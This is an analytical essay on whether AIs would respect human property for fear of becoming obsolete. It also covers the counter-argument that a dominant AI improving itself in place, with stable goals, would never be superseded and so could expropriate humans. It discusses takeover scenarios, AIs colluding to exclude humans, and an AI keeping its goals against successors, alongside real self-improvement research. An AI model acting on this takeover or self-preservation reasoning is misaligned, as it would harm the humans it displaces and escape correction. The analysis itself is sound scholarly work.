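# Could an AI improve itself and never be superseded?

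## The argument from future obsolescence and the reply to it

Many researchers expect AI systems to outperform humans one day at nearly every kind of work. Humans would then share the world with agents that could take their property or their lives at little risk. One response is to try to build AIs that care about people. Another is to look for reasons why even an AI that doesn't care about people would leave them alone. According to the obsolescence argument, today's powerful AIs would do so out of self-interest. Better AIs will one day surpass them, so they will want a rule that protects whoever has fallen behind, and the same rule can protect humans.

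The argument relies on an analogy with human ageing. People in their prime tolerate pensions and the property rights of the frail partly because they expect to become frail themselves. One reply is that software need not age. An AI that could keep expanding and rewriting itself without changing its goals might never fall behind others, and it would then gain nothing from a rule protecting those who have fallen behind.

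### Goals, successors and singletons

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The standard example in this literature is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. It values money, factories and its own survival only as means to that goal, so it would accept being switched off if its replacement made more paperclips. *Alignment* is the match between a system's goals and those of its builder, which may be a human or another AI.

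*Self-modification* means that an AI changes its own program, the numerical weights it learned in training, or the hardware it runs on. *Self-improvement in place* here means self-modification that makes the AI more capable without a separate system taking over. A *successor* is a separate, more capable system that takes over the role or power of an earlier one. AI companies today advance mostly by succession, training a new model and retiring the old one.

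An AI is *superseded* when a more capable agent has surpassed it so far that it depends on that agent's restraint. This is a stronger condition than being out of date. An old AI that nobody would hire is obsolete in the labour market, but if it still controls the power stations and the army, it does not depend on any other agent's restraint. A superseded AI is in danger of *expropriation*, the taking of property from a party that cannot defend it.

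*Singleton* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making agency at the top level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. A world government could be one, and so could an AI, even if it ran on many machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, offer a workable test for what counts as a single AI in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They count any amount of machinery as one AI if it "does not seriously compete with itself" while it expands, so a million copies working towards the same end would qualify.

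### Barnett's statement of the argument

The most explicit version is in Barnett (2024), *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Barnett says an AI can be "aligned" in two senses. It might try to do what a person wants because it shares the person's values, or because it gets something in return, as a restaurant does when it feeds strangers. He thinks the second kind of alignment is much easier to bring about, and he describes a society based on it. AIs own property and sell their labour. Humans, whose labour may be worth little by then, live on their capital and on legal privileges kept from earlier times. A paperclip maximiser in this society, for example, gets a job and spends its wages on paperclips.

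Barnett gives several reasons why AIs would not simply take what humans own. They would inherit human norms, which make robbing the old unpopular. They would also want to keep the rule of law, because it makes the world predictable enough to plan for the long term. A takeover might fail, and even a successful war costs more than trade. Finally, he argues that AIs would "get old" too, as newer and better AIs arrive, and so would not want it to become normal to rob "the type of agent they may one day become".

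Barnett does not number his steps, but the sentence contains three:

1. AIs will be superseded. However capable an AI is now, more capable agents will one day surpass it, and it will depend on their restraint.
2. How AIs treat the weak now affects how stronger agents will treat those same AIs later.
3. So AIs have a self-interested reason to protect the weak, humans included.

The argument depends on two assumptions. First, the AI must care about what happens once it is weak, as a paperclip maximiser would if its savings were still buying paperclips. Second, future AIs must class humans and outdated AIs together as "the weak". If they classed them separately, an AI could rob humans without setting a precedent for being robbed itself.

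Barnett's claim is weaker than the numbered form of his argument may suggest. He writes that AIs "could" have this reason, which is one among several. He is also talking about what AIs do collectively, and he explained to a critic under the post that he leaves the lone thief to the ordinary law against theft. The argument doesn't require certainty that an AI will be superseded. A modest chance can justify restraint if the AI gives up little by it, and an AI that controls most of an enormous economy might give up very little by leaving humans their property. The reason weakens as the chance of being superseded falls.

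Most critics dispute premise 2, the claim that present conduct shapes later treatment. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody considers a farmer a thief for collecting his hens' eggs. AIs could similarly respect one another's property but not humans', especially if they could inspect each other's minds and didn't have to judge trustworthiness from past behaviour. This objection works even if every AI eventually becomes obsolete. The reply from self-improvement is separate, and could succeed even if AIs always followed precedent.

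### Two relatives of the argument

The economist Robin Hanson compared future humans to retirees well before Barnett did, in the blog post *Prefer Law to Values* (10 October 2009, according to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*). Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they had to leave their country and pick another. They would want a place that paid well for their skills and kept predation in check, and would not seek out short, sickly inhabitants or study their answers to a values survey. Someone choosing where to retire would worry less about skills but would still want the law to hold. Humans living among vastly more capable robots would be like the retiree, because they would have little to sell and their comfort would depend on the robots' respect for property. Hanson thought humans could have a long and prosperous future if the robots used the same law to keep the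 peace with them as they used among themselves.

In Hanson's argument, only the humans grow old and retire. The robots keep the law because they need it now to deal with each other. An AI that never aged would therefore still have this reason for restraint, provided it had peers to keep the peace with.

Hanson's later work moves closer to Barnett. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by "ems", software emulations of particular human brains. In a passage quoted in an Econlib review (2016), he hopes that ordinary humans will become the retirees of this economy. Ems may be reluctant to expropriate them if the two groups rely on the same or closely linked legal, financial and political systems and keep up social ties. The reviewer thought this much weaker than it looks. But ems do wear out. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson said a long-lived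 em might have a useful career of perhaps a century of experienced time, after which it must retire to a slower speed. Em and human retirees would then have a common interest in whatever came next. Premise 1 requires such a common interest, which the robots of 2009 lacked.

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, argues in *The case for AI property rights* (last edited 3 January 2026) that the law should let AIs earn wages and own things, because an AI with assets has something to lose when property becomes insecure. His argument relies on the fear, which an owner can have at any age, of being the next to lose property. As an example, he asks why the other forty-nine American states do not seize Alaska's wealth, which is roughly a trillion dollars. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and they would win any war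 over it. He thinks they refrain mainly because everybody else would start to wonder who would be next. Even those whose own property stayed safe would find less to buy, since people who expect to lose what they make stop making it.

His historical case is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, under which the state took over industry without compensation and requisitioned the peasants' crops. He told the podcast host Daniel Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40% (Filan 2026, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*). A civil war was under way in the same years, so the figures don't isolate the effect of expropriation. The people who lost their property were also producing the output. Filan made a similar point, arguing that if humans in 2100 own things but produce nothing, AIs could take their property without losing any output, while sparing every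 AI that still did some useful work.

In his answer, Assadi imagines three grades of AI, with A the weakest and C the best. The A-grade AIs earn wages and save until nobody needs them. They are then in the same position as the humans, holding property and producing nothing. A norm that lets useful agents liquidate useless ones is therefore bad for anyone who will later become useless. Filan took this to assume that every AI *will* become obsolete, and Assadi added that it is enough that they *may*.

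The spoken version comes close to Barnett's argument, while the written one rests on broader grounds. In the essay, an AI has reason to worry about expropriation next week, on any pretext, and about the damage to its customers and suppliers. Assadi calls secure property a focal point, an arrangement that everyone sticks to because they expect everyone else to. This arrangement does not depend on affection or shared values, and he does not assume that AIs would ever want to hire a human.

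Assadi makes an exception for a single AI that rapidly surpassed all of human civilisation, though he thinks this outcome unlikely. Such an AI would not need the existing economy, and there would be no other agents to draw a lesson from what it did. Where only one agent matters, he writes, "there are no coordination problems", so the AI would have no instrumental reason to leave humans anything.

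Assadi's exception for a lone AI resembles the reply from self-improvement but rests on different grounds. The lone AI has no audience, so its conduct sets no precedent for anyone, and premise 2 fails. It could still be superseded, since it might build something better than itself in fifty years and find itself at that system's mercy. An AI that can never fall behind, by contrast, may have many onlookers who remember its conduct, but it will never be in a weak position where their memory could affect it.

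### The reply

No single text seems to state the reply in full, with everything it needs. Its parts lie in separate works. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, came nearest in a short comment under Barnett's post, where he guessed that AIs might enhance their own intelligence and so bring the cycle of obsolescence to a quick stop. In Filan's interview Assadi himself raises the possibility that upgrades could keep AIs in the economy indefinitely. Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible, though a hard call, that one AI will use a first-mover advantage to dominate its competitors and control the world. Put together, the parts make this argument:

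1. A dominant AI can keep growing more capable by improving itself in place.
2. It can keep its final goals while it grows.
3. It can tell that it has kept them.
4. No rival overtakes it.
5. So it need never be superseded, and it can know this.
6. So a precedent that protects the superseded is worth nothing to it, and gives it no reason to protect the weak.

Step 5 contradicts premise 1 of the obsolescence argument, that AIs will be superseded. The reply is compatible with premise 2, that stronger agents would treat an AI as it had treated others, because on this reply the AI never faces stronger agents.

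The reply applies only to one AI, or to a group of AIs that act as one. Every other AI may still become obsolete and want a rule against expropriation. Barnett and Assadi could answer that these other AIs would enforce the rule, and Assadi does suggest that lesser AIs might refuse to work for one that had begun expropriating. But that would give the AI a reason to fear retaliation now, whether or not it expected to become obsolete.

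Assadi replied that if upgrades can keep AIs useful, they might keep humans useful too. Filan doubted this because developers can log an AI's training data and look at all of its neurons, and could design it from the start to be easy to upgrade, whereas the brain did not evolve to be upgraded. Assadi answered that a digital emulation of a human would have much the same advantages, and Filan conceded that AI development so far has mostly produced bigger and more confusing systems. Even if Assadi is right about the engineering, his reply does little to support the obsolescence argument. Humans who kept pace with AIs would not need a precedent to protect them, and their success would not protect humans who could not keep up. A dominant AI might also control who got the upgrades.

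The reply addresses only reasons that come from precedent, and there are others. The economist Henry Thompson (2025) models a superintelligence that tries to acquire as much as it can. In the model, competition between such AIs reduces their predation when humans can flee from one to another. Even a monopolist refrains from taking everything, because it has an "encompassing interest" in humanity's output, much as a secure ruler profits from subjects who go on producing. An AI that never ages could have that interest in full. But the interest lasts only while humans produce something the AI values, so it would not protect Assadi's humans, who live purely on what they own.

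### What the reply needs

Continued growth matters because an AI that stops improving can be surpassed. If the only way to get a better system were to train a new one, a dominant AI would eventually have to hand over to it or hold back progress permanently. But the growth need not be endless, because, as Filan suggested, designers may at some point exhaust the improvements that a given amount of matter allows. An AI that had reached this limit could be matched but not surpassed by anything with the same resources, which would support the reply. Assadi objected that fashions would keep changing, so even an AI with a perfect grasp of engine design might find that its work was no longer wanted. But that would make it obsolete only in the labour market, and a dominant AI would not come to depend on anyone's restraint just because nobody wanted to hire it.

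Greater capability alone does not secure what the reply promises. A paperclip maximiser might make itself a hundred times more capable but end up wanting stamps instead. No outsider would have overtaken it, and the leading machine would in some sense still be the same one, but by the standard of its original goal it would have lost everything. Bostrom calls an agent's instrumental reason to prevent such changes *goal-content integrity*, and unintended change of this kind is called *goal drift*. Assadi expects drift. He told Filan that values do not sit in a separate file that the rest of the system leaves alone, either in an AI or in a human brain.

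If an AI could pass its goals to a successor as reliably as it could keep them through an upgrade, it would no longer need to improve itself in place. An AI that cares only about its final goal would lose nothing by handing control to a successor with exactly the same goals, since the successor would do what the old AI would have done with the same powers. Yudkowsky and Soares extend the idea to several AIs, which might jointly build one successor to represent their combined goals, or fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition.

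The AI needs to verify all this because the obsolescence argument is about what an AI has reason to do, and its reasons depend on what it can know. If its goals would survive every upgrade but it could not establish this beforehand, it would have to plan for the chance that the next upgraded agent will want something else and hold all the power. A norm under which strong agents respect the projects of those they have outgrown would then have some value to it again. Checking afterwards is less help, because the changed system would be the judge, and it may be content with goals its earlier self would have rejected.

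A singleton has no rivals by definition, so it seems to satisfy this part of the reply automatically. But defeating others does not stop its own next version from superseding it, so the questions about goals and checking remain open. An AI with competitors faces a harder choice. It can refuse every upgrade it cannot verify, which keeps its goals safe but could let a less careful competitor overtake it. Or it can accept an unverified upgrade and risk becoming the thing that supersedes it.

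## When a rule protecting the obsolete is worth keeping

Economists studied the problem behind the obsolescence argument long before anyone applied it to AI, because it also arises with pensions. Workers support people who are too old to repay them, and hope that later workers will do the same for them. The philosopher Joseph Heath calls this *indirect reciprocity*, meaning that the person you help need not be the person who later helps you. Heath (2025) points out in *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation* that private savings depend on it as well. A retiree's bank balance is only a claim on goods that younger people still have to produce. They could default on the debt, for example through hyperinflation. The humans who live on capital in Barnett's future would hold the same kind of claim on the output of AIs.

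Economists study such arrangements using games with *overlapping generations*. New players keep entering, each player lives for a fixed number of periods, and the game has no last period, so young and old players always coexist. All the players are selfish, so the puzzle is why the young would give anything up for the old.

### Hammond's pension game

The simplest of these games comes from Hammond's *Charity* (1975). *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations* (Prescott and Ríos-Rull, 2000) gives a version with numbers. Each player lives for two periods and receives 3 units of food when young and 1 when old. Food spoils, so nobody can save it. The only decision is how much food each young player gives to the one old player alive at the time.

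A player's lifetime utility is the logarithm of what they eat when young plus the logarithm of what they eat when old. Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the quantities, we can compare two lives by multiplying the amounts eaten in each. If nobody gives anything, every life scores 3 × 1 = 3. If every young player gives 1 unit, every life scores 2 × 2 = 4, so everybody is better off. But a player does best by giving nothing when young and still receiving a gift when old, which scores 3 × 2 = 6.

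Hammond showed that a rule can remove this temptation. Each young player gives 1 unit if every earlier player gave 1 unit, and otherwise gives nothing. Consider player 5:

- If the record is clean and player 5 gives, player 6 gives in turn, and player 5 scores 4. If player 5 keeps everything, player 6 sees the breach and gives nothing, and player 5 scores 3. So player 5 gives.
- If player 4 has already broken the rule, player 6 will give nothing whatever player 5 does. Player 5 would score 2 × 1 = 2 by giving and 3 by keeping everything. So player 5 keeps everything.

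The second calculation shows that the threat is believable, because once the rule has broken down, withholding the gift is also the punisher's best option. Game theorists call this a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which each player does as well as possible from every point in the game, including points reached only after a breach.

Hammond's rule is harsh because one breach ends support for good, and players who did nothing wrong grow old without help. *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods* (Rangel, 2003) describes a milder rule that punishes only the offender. If player 5 gives nothing, player 6 gives nothing to player 5, and this counts as obeying the rule. Player 7 then supports player 6 as usual. Player 5 scores 3, as under Hammond's rule, and player 6 scores 6. If player 6 pardons player 5 instead, that counts as a fresh offence, so player 7 gives player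 6 nothing and player 6 scores only 2. In a society of AIs with such a rule, an AI that robbed its outdated elders would lose its own protection once better AIs surpassed it, and the AI that then took its property would stay in good standing.

Rangel proves that if selfish generations can sustain a pattern of transfers at all, they can sustain it with this milder rule. They can sustain it only if every generation does at least as well by giving and later receiving as it would on its own.

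Hammond's players each make one decision, but others have studied groups whose members work side by side for many periods. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, found that mortal members cooperate more in an organisation without an end date than they would in a one-off encounter, and that it can be best to give the youngest the most arduous tasks. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved that such a group can come close to any mutually beneficial outcome if lives are long enough and overlap for long enough. Even so, Dickson and Shepsle explain in *Working and Shirking* that nobody contributes in their last period, because they can't be punished afterwards, so the most a group can hope for is that everyone works until then.

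### Why the rule may still fail

These results show only that support for the old is possible among selfish players. In Hammond's game, nobody ever giving anything is also an equilibrium. If player 5 expects nothing from player 6, player 5 has no reason to give, and the same holds for every other player.

Prescott and Ríos-Rull raise a further objection. The first old player receives a gift without having given one, and so scores 6 where everyone later scores 4. Any later generation would like the same advantage, and could try to get it by abandoning the old, announcing that the rule starts today, and waiting for its own gift. Under Hammond's rule this is a breach, which the next player punishes. But Prescott and Ríos-Rull argue that the next player is in the same situation as the first giver, and that rational players would expect the same behaviour in the same situation. Among AIs, a new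 generation could seize everything that humans and older AIs owned, then declare that property rights must be respected from that day on.

They do find a pattern of gifts that nobody wants to restart. The first giver hands over 1/3 of a unit, the next 1/2, the next 3/5, and the gifts keep rising towards 1. Every life then scores 4, including the first old player's (3 × 4/3). However, the earliest beneficiaries, who never supported anybody, receive the least. If humans were the first beneficiaries of a rule among AIs, the analogy would suggest only partial protection for them.

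The rule also depends on a long record of past behaviour. Rangel cites a proof by Venkataraman Bhaskar (1998) that if players can see only what the last few generations did, nobody cooperates in the only equilibrium without randomised choices. One difficulty is that a player who withholds a gift as punishment looks exactly like an offender to anyone who cannot see the earlier breach. AIs might well keep better records than people do.

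*An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) found at best weak support for the theory in the laboratory. It compared two-person organisations in which one member left at a time with organisations in which both left together. In the first kind, newcomers responded to what had happened before they arrived, as the theory predicts, but this did not raise cooperation by much.

### A player who never grows old

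Now suppose that player 10 will stay young forever. Player 10 receives 3 units in every period and will never need a gift, so giving to player 9 would be a pure loss. Player 9 knows this, and would score 2 × 1 = 2 by supporting player 8 but 3 by keeping everything, so player 9 gives nothing either. Player 8 foresees that, and the same reasoning leads back to player 1, so the rule collapses long before player 10 arrives.

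Player 10 breaks the rule because it will never need anything that younger players could withhold. Living for ever would not by itself make it do so. An immortal member of a group like Cremer's or Kandori's would still benefit from the others' work, and it might even be easier to keep honest than a mortal one, because it would have no last period in which to shirk unpunished.

Heath (1997) had found the same kind of collapse in a game with longer lives, in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice*. He was defending the philosopher David Gauthier, who derives morality from bargains between self-interested people, against the charge that such people would use up resources at their descendants' expense. *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (Arrhenius 1999) gives a simplified version of the game. Four people of different ages are alive at any time, and each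 lives for four periods. If *x* of them cooperate, each cooperator gets 2*x* and each defector gets 2*x* + 3. If nobody cooperates, everyone gets 3. The rule is that everyone cooperates until their last period, and any earlier defection ends cooperation for good. Someone who follows it gets 6 in each of the first three periods and 9 in the last, for a total of 27. Someone who defects at the first opportunity gets 7 and then 3 in each of the remaining three periods, for a total of 16.

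Suppose the four grow corn, and the people alive in period 1 use a fertiliser that increases their own harvest but kills the soil from period 5 onwards. Cooperation is then impossible in period 5, so the threat of ending it no longer restrains anyone in period 4. Cooperation therefore fails in period 4 too, which removes the threat in period 3, and so on back to the start. An ageless AI undermines the rule in the same way.

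Heath drew the hopeful conclusion that the people in period 1 won't use the fertiliser if they are rational, because they would lose from the collapse. Similarly, every ordinary AI would have a selfish reason to stop any other AI from becoming ageless, though it would also need the power to do so.

Heath thought he saw a real case of unravelling in the Canada Pension Plan. The baby boomers had paid too little into it, which left younger people with such a large bill that many boomers expected them to refuse to pay it. He believed some boomers wanted to leave the plan themselves because of that expectation.

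Arrhenius doubts that this kind of backward reasoning deserves much weight. It requires everyone to be rational and to believe that everyone else is. It also gives odd results elsewhere. For example, a professor announces an exam for next week, on a day when the students will have no good reason to expect it. The students argue that it cannot be on Friday, because by then they would expect it, and therefore not on Thursday either, and so on until they have ruled out the whole week. Then the exam takes place and surprises them. AIs might come closer than students to the ideal the argument assumes, but even one doubt about what the last player will do weakens the argument.

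Arrhenius also shows that a temporary breakdown need not spread. If the soil is dead in period 5 but recovers in period 6, the youngest person in period 4 still gets 22 over a lifetime by cooperating whenever there is something to gain from it, compared with at most 14 by defecting immediately. So an AI that dominated the world for a while and then fell behind might not destroy the rule, provided that AIs which lived through its reign could expect to cooperate again afterwards. But with four generations alive at once, cooperation can survive only two dead periods, because after three nobody alive in period 4 would live to see the recovery. Even a temporary reign could therefore unravel the rule if no earlier AI could expect to outlast it.

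Unravelling also requires the players to know which AI will break the rule, because the backward reasoning needs a starting point. Heath notes that his results can survive if the number of generations is finite but nobody is sure when the last one will come. The same is true of Hammond's game. Let *h* be the probability each ordinary player assigns to the next player being ageless and giving nothing. A player who gives 1 unit then has an expected utility of log 2 + (1 − *h*) log 2, compared with log 3 for keeping everything. Giving is better as long as *h* is below about 0.41. Ordinary AIs could therefore keep the rule going even if each thought the next AI had a one in three chance of being the last.

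Whether a dominant AI has any use for a rule protecting the obsolete depends on how likely it thinks it is to become obsolete itself. An AI that knows it will never be superseded has no uncertainty about this to restrain it.

### How likely obsolescence has to be

A simple inequality shows how much that estimate matters. It is an illustration, as are the numbers in it, and comes from none of the authors discussed here. Upholding the rule pays for an AI if

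*d* × *p* × *q* × *b* > *c*

where

- *c* is the cost of upholding the rule, which is mainly what the AI could have gained by taking the property of weaker parties;
- *b* is the value to the AI of protection if it does become obsolete;
- *p* is the chance that it will become obsolete, in the sense of being superseded;
- *q* is how far upholding the rule now raises its chance of receiving protection then;
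- *d* is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the AI cares about that later time compared with the present.

Let *c* = 1, *b* = 100, *q* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.9. The left-hand side is then 18*p*, so the rule is worth upholding if *p* is above 1/18, or about 0.056. At *p* = 0.5 the expected return is 9. At *p* = 0.02 it is 0.36, which is less than *c*, so the AI does better by taking what it wants. The reply from self-improvement therefore requires a low *p*, but it can still hold if there is some doubt about whether an AI will stay on top for ever.

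The threshold for *p* depends on the other quantities. For an AI with an enormous economy to lose, *b* might be 1,000. The threshold would then fall to about 0.0056, and a 2% chance of obsolescence would be enough to justify restraint. Impatience raises the threshold. If an AI discounts the future by 5% a year and does not expect to fall behind for fifty years, *d* is only about 0.08, and with the original values of *b* and *q* the threshold rises to about 0.65. A paperclip maximiser that cared equally about paperclips at all dates would not discount the future.

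If *q* is small enough, the rule is not worth keeping at any value of *p*. At *q* = 0.01 the left-hand side is 0.9*p*, which is less than the cost even for an AI that is certain to become obsolete.

The value of *q* also depends on who does the superseding. Stronger agents have a selfish reason to follow precedent only if they might be surpassed in turn. If an AI expects an ageless rival to overtake it, *p* is high but *q* is close to zero, and it gains nothing from restraint. The obsolescence argument therefore requires both that today's strongest AI will one day fall behind and that the AIs that overtake it think they might fall behind too.

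### Lone thieves and collective decisions

Some objections to the obsolescence argument concern *q* rather than *p*. A commenter under Barnett's post complained that he had ignored the literature on collective action. If an AI can rob an older one and get away with it, and the norm against robbery breaks down only after many such thefts, then one more theft makes almost no difference to whether the norm survives. A rational AI might as well steal before the others do. In the inequality, if a thousand AIs share equally in upholding the norm, each one's *q* is 0.0002 instead of 0.2. Even an AI certain to become obsolete would then expect a return of only 0.018 for giving up 1.

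Barnett left such thieves to the law because his argument was about expropriation that a whole society agrees on. If people learned that the wealth of everyone over 90 was about to be taken, he wrote, they would assume a collective decision, not a lone thief. A norm stops such decisions, and most agents want to keep it because it will protect them in their own old age. The commenter accused Barnett of retreating from his original claim to one that was easier to defend.

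Barnett's distinction seems to meet the objection for collective decisions. A society that votes to strip the old of their property sets the precedent with that vote, so *q* can be large. Hammond's game avoids the problem by having only one player in each generation, but Rangel extends his own model to elections and finds that selfish voters can keep a pension system going if a majority gains from it. The distinction leaves out expropriation that nobody decides on, in which thousands of AIs each take a little and the law gradually stops being enforced. Barnett needs the AIs to keep paying for enforcement that protects others, which is also a collective-action problem.

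No one else's conduct can dilute the precedent a single dominant AI sets for how to treat the weak. If that AI were ever superseded, its successor could look up exactly how it had treated them.

### Whose property the rule covers

The other objection is the one from the farmer and his hens, that AIs could respect each other's property but not ours. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares also support it with human history. People never respected the property of dodos, and until fairly recently they often did not respect that of humans from other cultures. The protection that animals do have reflects human values and tastes. Two AIs that agreed not to take each other's property would not need to agree that most of the Earth belonged to humans. Humans could not put up much of a fight, and all AIs would gain by leaving their claim out of the agreement.

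They add that if AIs found it hard to inspect each other's minds, they could redesign themselves to be visibly honest, or supervise the building of a third AI that both sides trusted. Humans could not take part, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

Assadi's view of property as a focal point suggests that a rule protecting the obsolete is worth keeping because an exception for one group would make all the others wonder who will be next. A rule against taking from anybody is easy to state, but an exception for humans would leave it unclear whether emulated humans are also excluded, or AIs so old that they are no more useful than humans. Any AI close to the line would have reason to fear that the exception might be widened to include it.

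But a focal point only has to be conspicuous, and the line between biological and artificial minds is very conspicuous. Human owners have denied animals property rights for thousands of years without worrying that they would lose their own. The treatment of other cultures complicates both sides' arguments. It shows that a society can keep property secure among its own members while robbing outsiders, but also that the line between members and outsiders need not follow species.

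Mind-reading weakens the obsolescence argument less than it may seem to, because it only works between AIs that exist at the same time. An AI that fears obsolescence is worried about agents that nobody has built yet. It cannot inspect those agents, so it may still have to rely on precedent unless it can control how they are built.

Rangel's model offers a way to bring humans under the rule even though they have nothing to give in return. In it, selfish generations will not otherwise pay for schools and the environment, which benefit people who cannot repay them, but they may do so if their pensions depend on it. AIs could similarly agree to protect an outdated AI only if it had spared both its elders and the humans. In Hammond's game, a young player who already gives 1 unit to the old could give up to another half unit to outsiders and still do no worse than without the rule, since 1.5 ×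 2 = 3. In Rangel's model, whether the arrangement can last depends on how much the givers give up, not on how much the outsiders benefit, so AIs would be more likely to tolerate humans who took few resources to protect. But nothing forces AIs to link the two duties, and they would do better without the link, which is Yudkowsky and Soares's point.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the humans to obey them. They predict, plausibly, that the humans will soon hold nearly all the power, whatever the law says. The mice's weakness alone can't explain this, because the old in Hammond's game are just as powerless and the young still support them. Every young player will be old one day and so has a reason to keep the rule, which the humans lack because they don't expect to become mice.

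## How an AI can grow more capable without building a successor

The first step of the reply is that a dominant AI can keep growing more capable by improving itself in place. How far this can go depends on which part of the AI changes. Most current AI agents are built around a large language model, whose abilities lie in its weights. Ordinary software, called a *harness* or *scaffold*, gives the model instructions, tools and memory, and controls what happens to its output. All of this runs on hardware. An AI could change only its chips, or everything except its goals.

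### Faster hardware and more copies

The least invasive option is to run the same program on faster chips, so that the AI does what it would have done anyway, but sooner. This leaves the weights and the harness unchanged, so it should not disturb the AI's goals.

How much an AI gains from adding hardware depends first on supply. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by the company that develops the Claude models, lists chip fabrication, electricity grid expansion and the bandwidth between chips among the things that could hold back AI progress. An AI would also have to keep buying hardware to maintain its share of the world's AI computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short notes from a research institute that tracks AI progress, that capacity was doubling every seven months in January 2026. At that rate, an AI that held a tenth of it and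 added nothing would hold about 3% a year later.

The work that an AI can't speed up also limits how much its speed helps. If it did 90% of a project a hundred times faster, but the other 10% was a drug trial that took as long as before, the whole project would go only about nine times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude began writing most of the company's code and human review became the bottleneck.

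An AI can also use extra hardware to run more copies of itself. By Yudkowsky and Soares's test, the copies count as one AI as long as they don't seriously compete with one another. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a modest version of this by giving three language models 89 tasks to carry out through a computer's command line. With one attempt at each task, the models solved 67.6% on average. With five independent attempts and a set of tests to pick out a correct one, they solved 82.0%. But when each model had to choose between its own attempts without the tests, the average rose only from 68.2% to 72.3%, because the models often couldn't recognise a right answer they had produced. Copies with the same weights are also likely to have the same blind spots, so there may be problems that no number of them would solve.

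Copies of an AI can do more if they share what they find. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents also spent perhaps ten times as many hours on the problem as the humans did, although running more copies is a way to add hours.

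### Tools and memory

Better tools and memory change what a model can see and do without changing its weights. An agent can even make the tools itself. Live-SWE-Agent, which fixes software bugs, revises its own harness, especially its tools, while working on a problem. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes it as the first software agent to do so continuously at runtime. This clearly improves the original agent, because the same running agent ends the job better equipped than it began.

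An AI can add notes to its memory indefinitely, but they make it more capable only if it can learn from them. Epoch AI tested this by having models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game, with the chance to learn from their mistakes. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that they learned.

One response is to let the agent improve how it handles its memory as well as what it stores. Recuris, the system in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), does this while keeping the underlying model and the improvement procedure fixed. Such a design may help a model make better use of its experience, but the model still does the reasoning, so its ability limits what a better memory can add.

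### Further training of its own weights

To raise that limit, an AI has to change its weights. Engineers normally choose the data for this. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, SEAL, that gives part of this job to the model. The model receives new information and writes a *self-edit*, which contains training examples and sometimes settings for the training process. Ordinary fine-tuning on the self-edit then changes the weights permanently. An outer loop of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, teaches the model to write self-edits that make the updated model perform better.

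In one experiment, the model had to answer questions about short passages it could no longer see. It answered 33.5% correctly after fine-tuning on the passages themselves, and 47.0% after fine-tuning on self-edits it wrote after the reinforcement learning. But as more updates accumulated, the model did worse on passages it had learned earlier, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

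Of the systems that change weights, SEAL is close to self-improvement in place, because it updates an existing model rather than training a new one from scratch. But it controls only part of the process. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up paper, explains that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but SEAL's self-edits contain only data and settings, which a fixed rule turns into new weights. Humans also choose the task and the measure of success. And SEAL does not enlarge the network, so whatever it learns must fit into a model of the same size.

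### Rewriting its own code

Some agents can change the software that produces their later improvements. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses the term *recursive self-improvement* only for this case, where one change affects how the AI makes the next. An agent that repeatedly updates its memory or weights under a fixed rule does not qualify.

The idea is older than language models. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it can prove that the rewrite would be beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with experiments. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. The language model inside it never changes.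 The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into a version of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding problems, and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

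After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of problems from SWE-bench, a test based on real faults in software projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents came up with features a human engineer might add, such as viewing a file by line numbers instead of all at once, or making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

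The new features also worked with other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original harness solved 19.0% of problems and the evolved one 59.5%. Still, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model limits what the system can achieve. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive are also fixed, and a single run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks.

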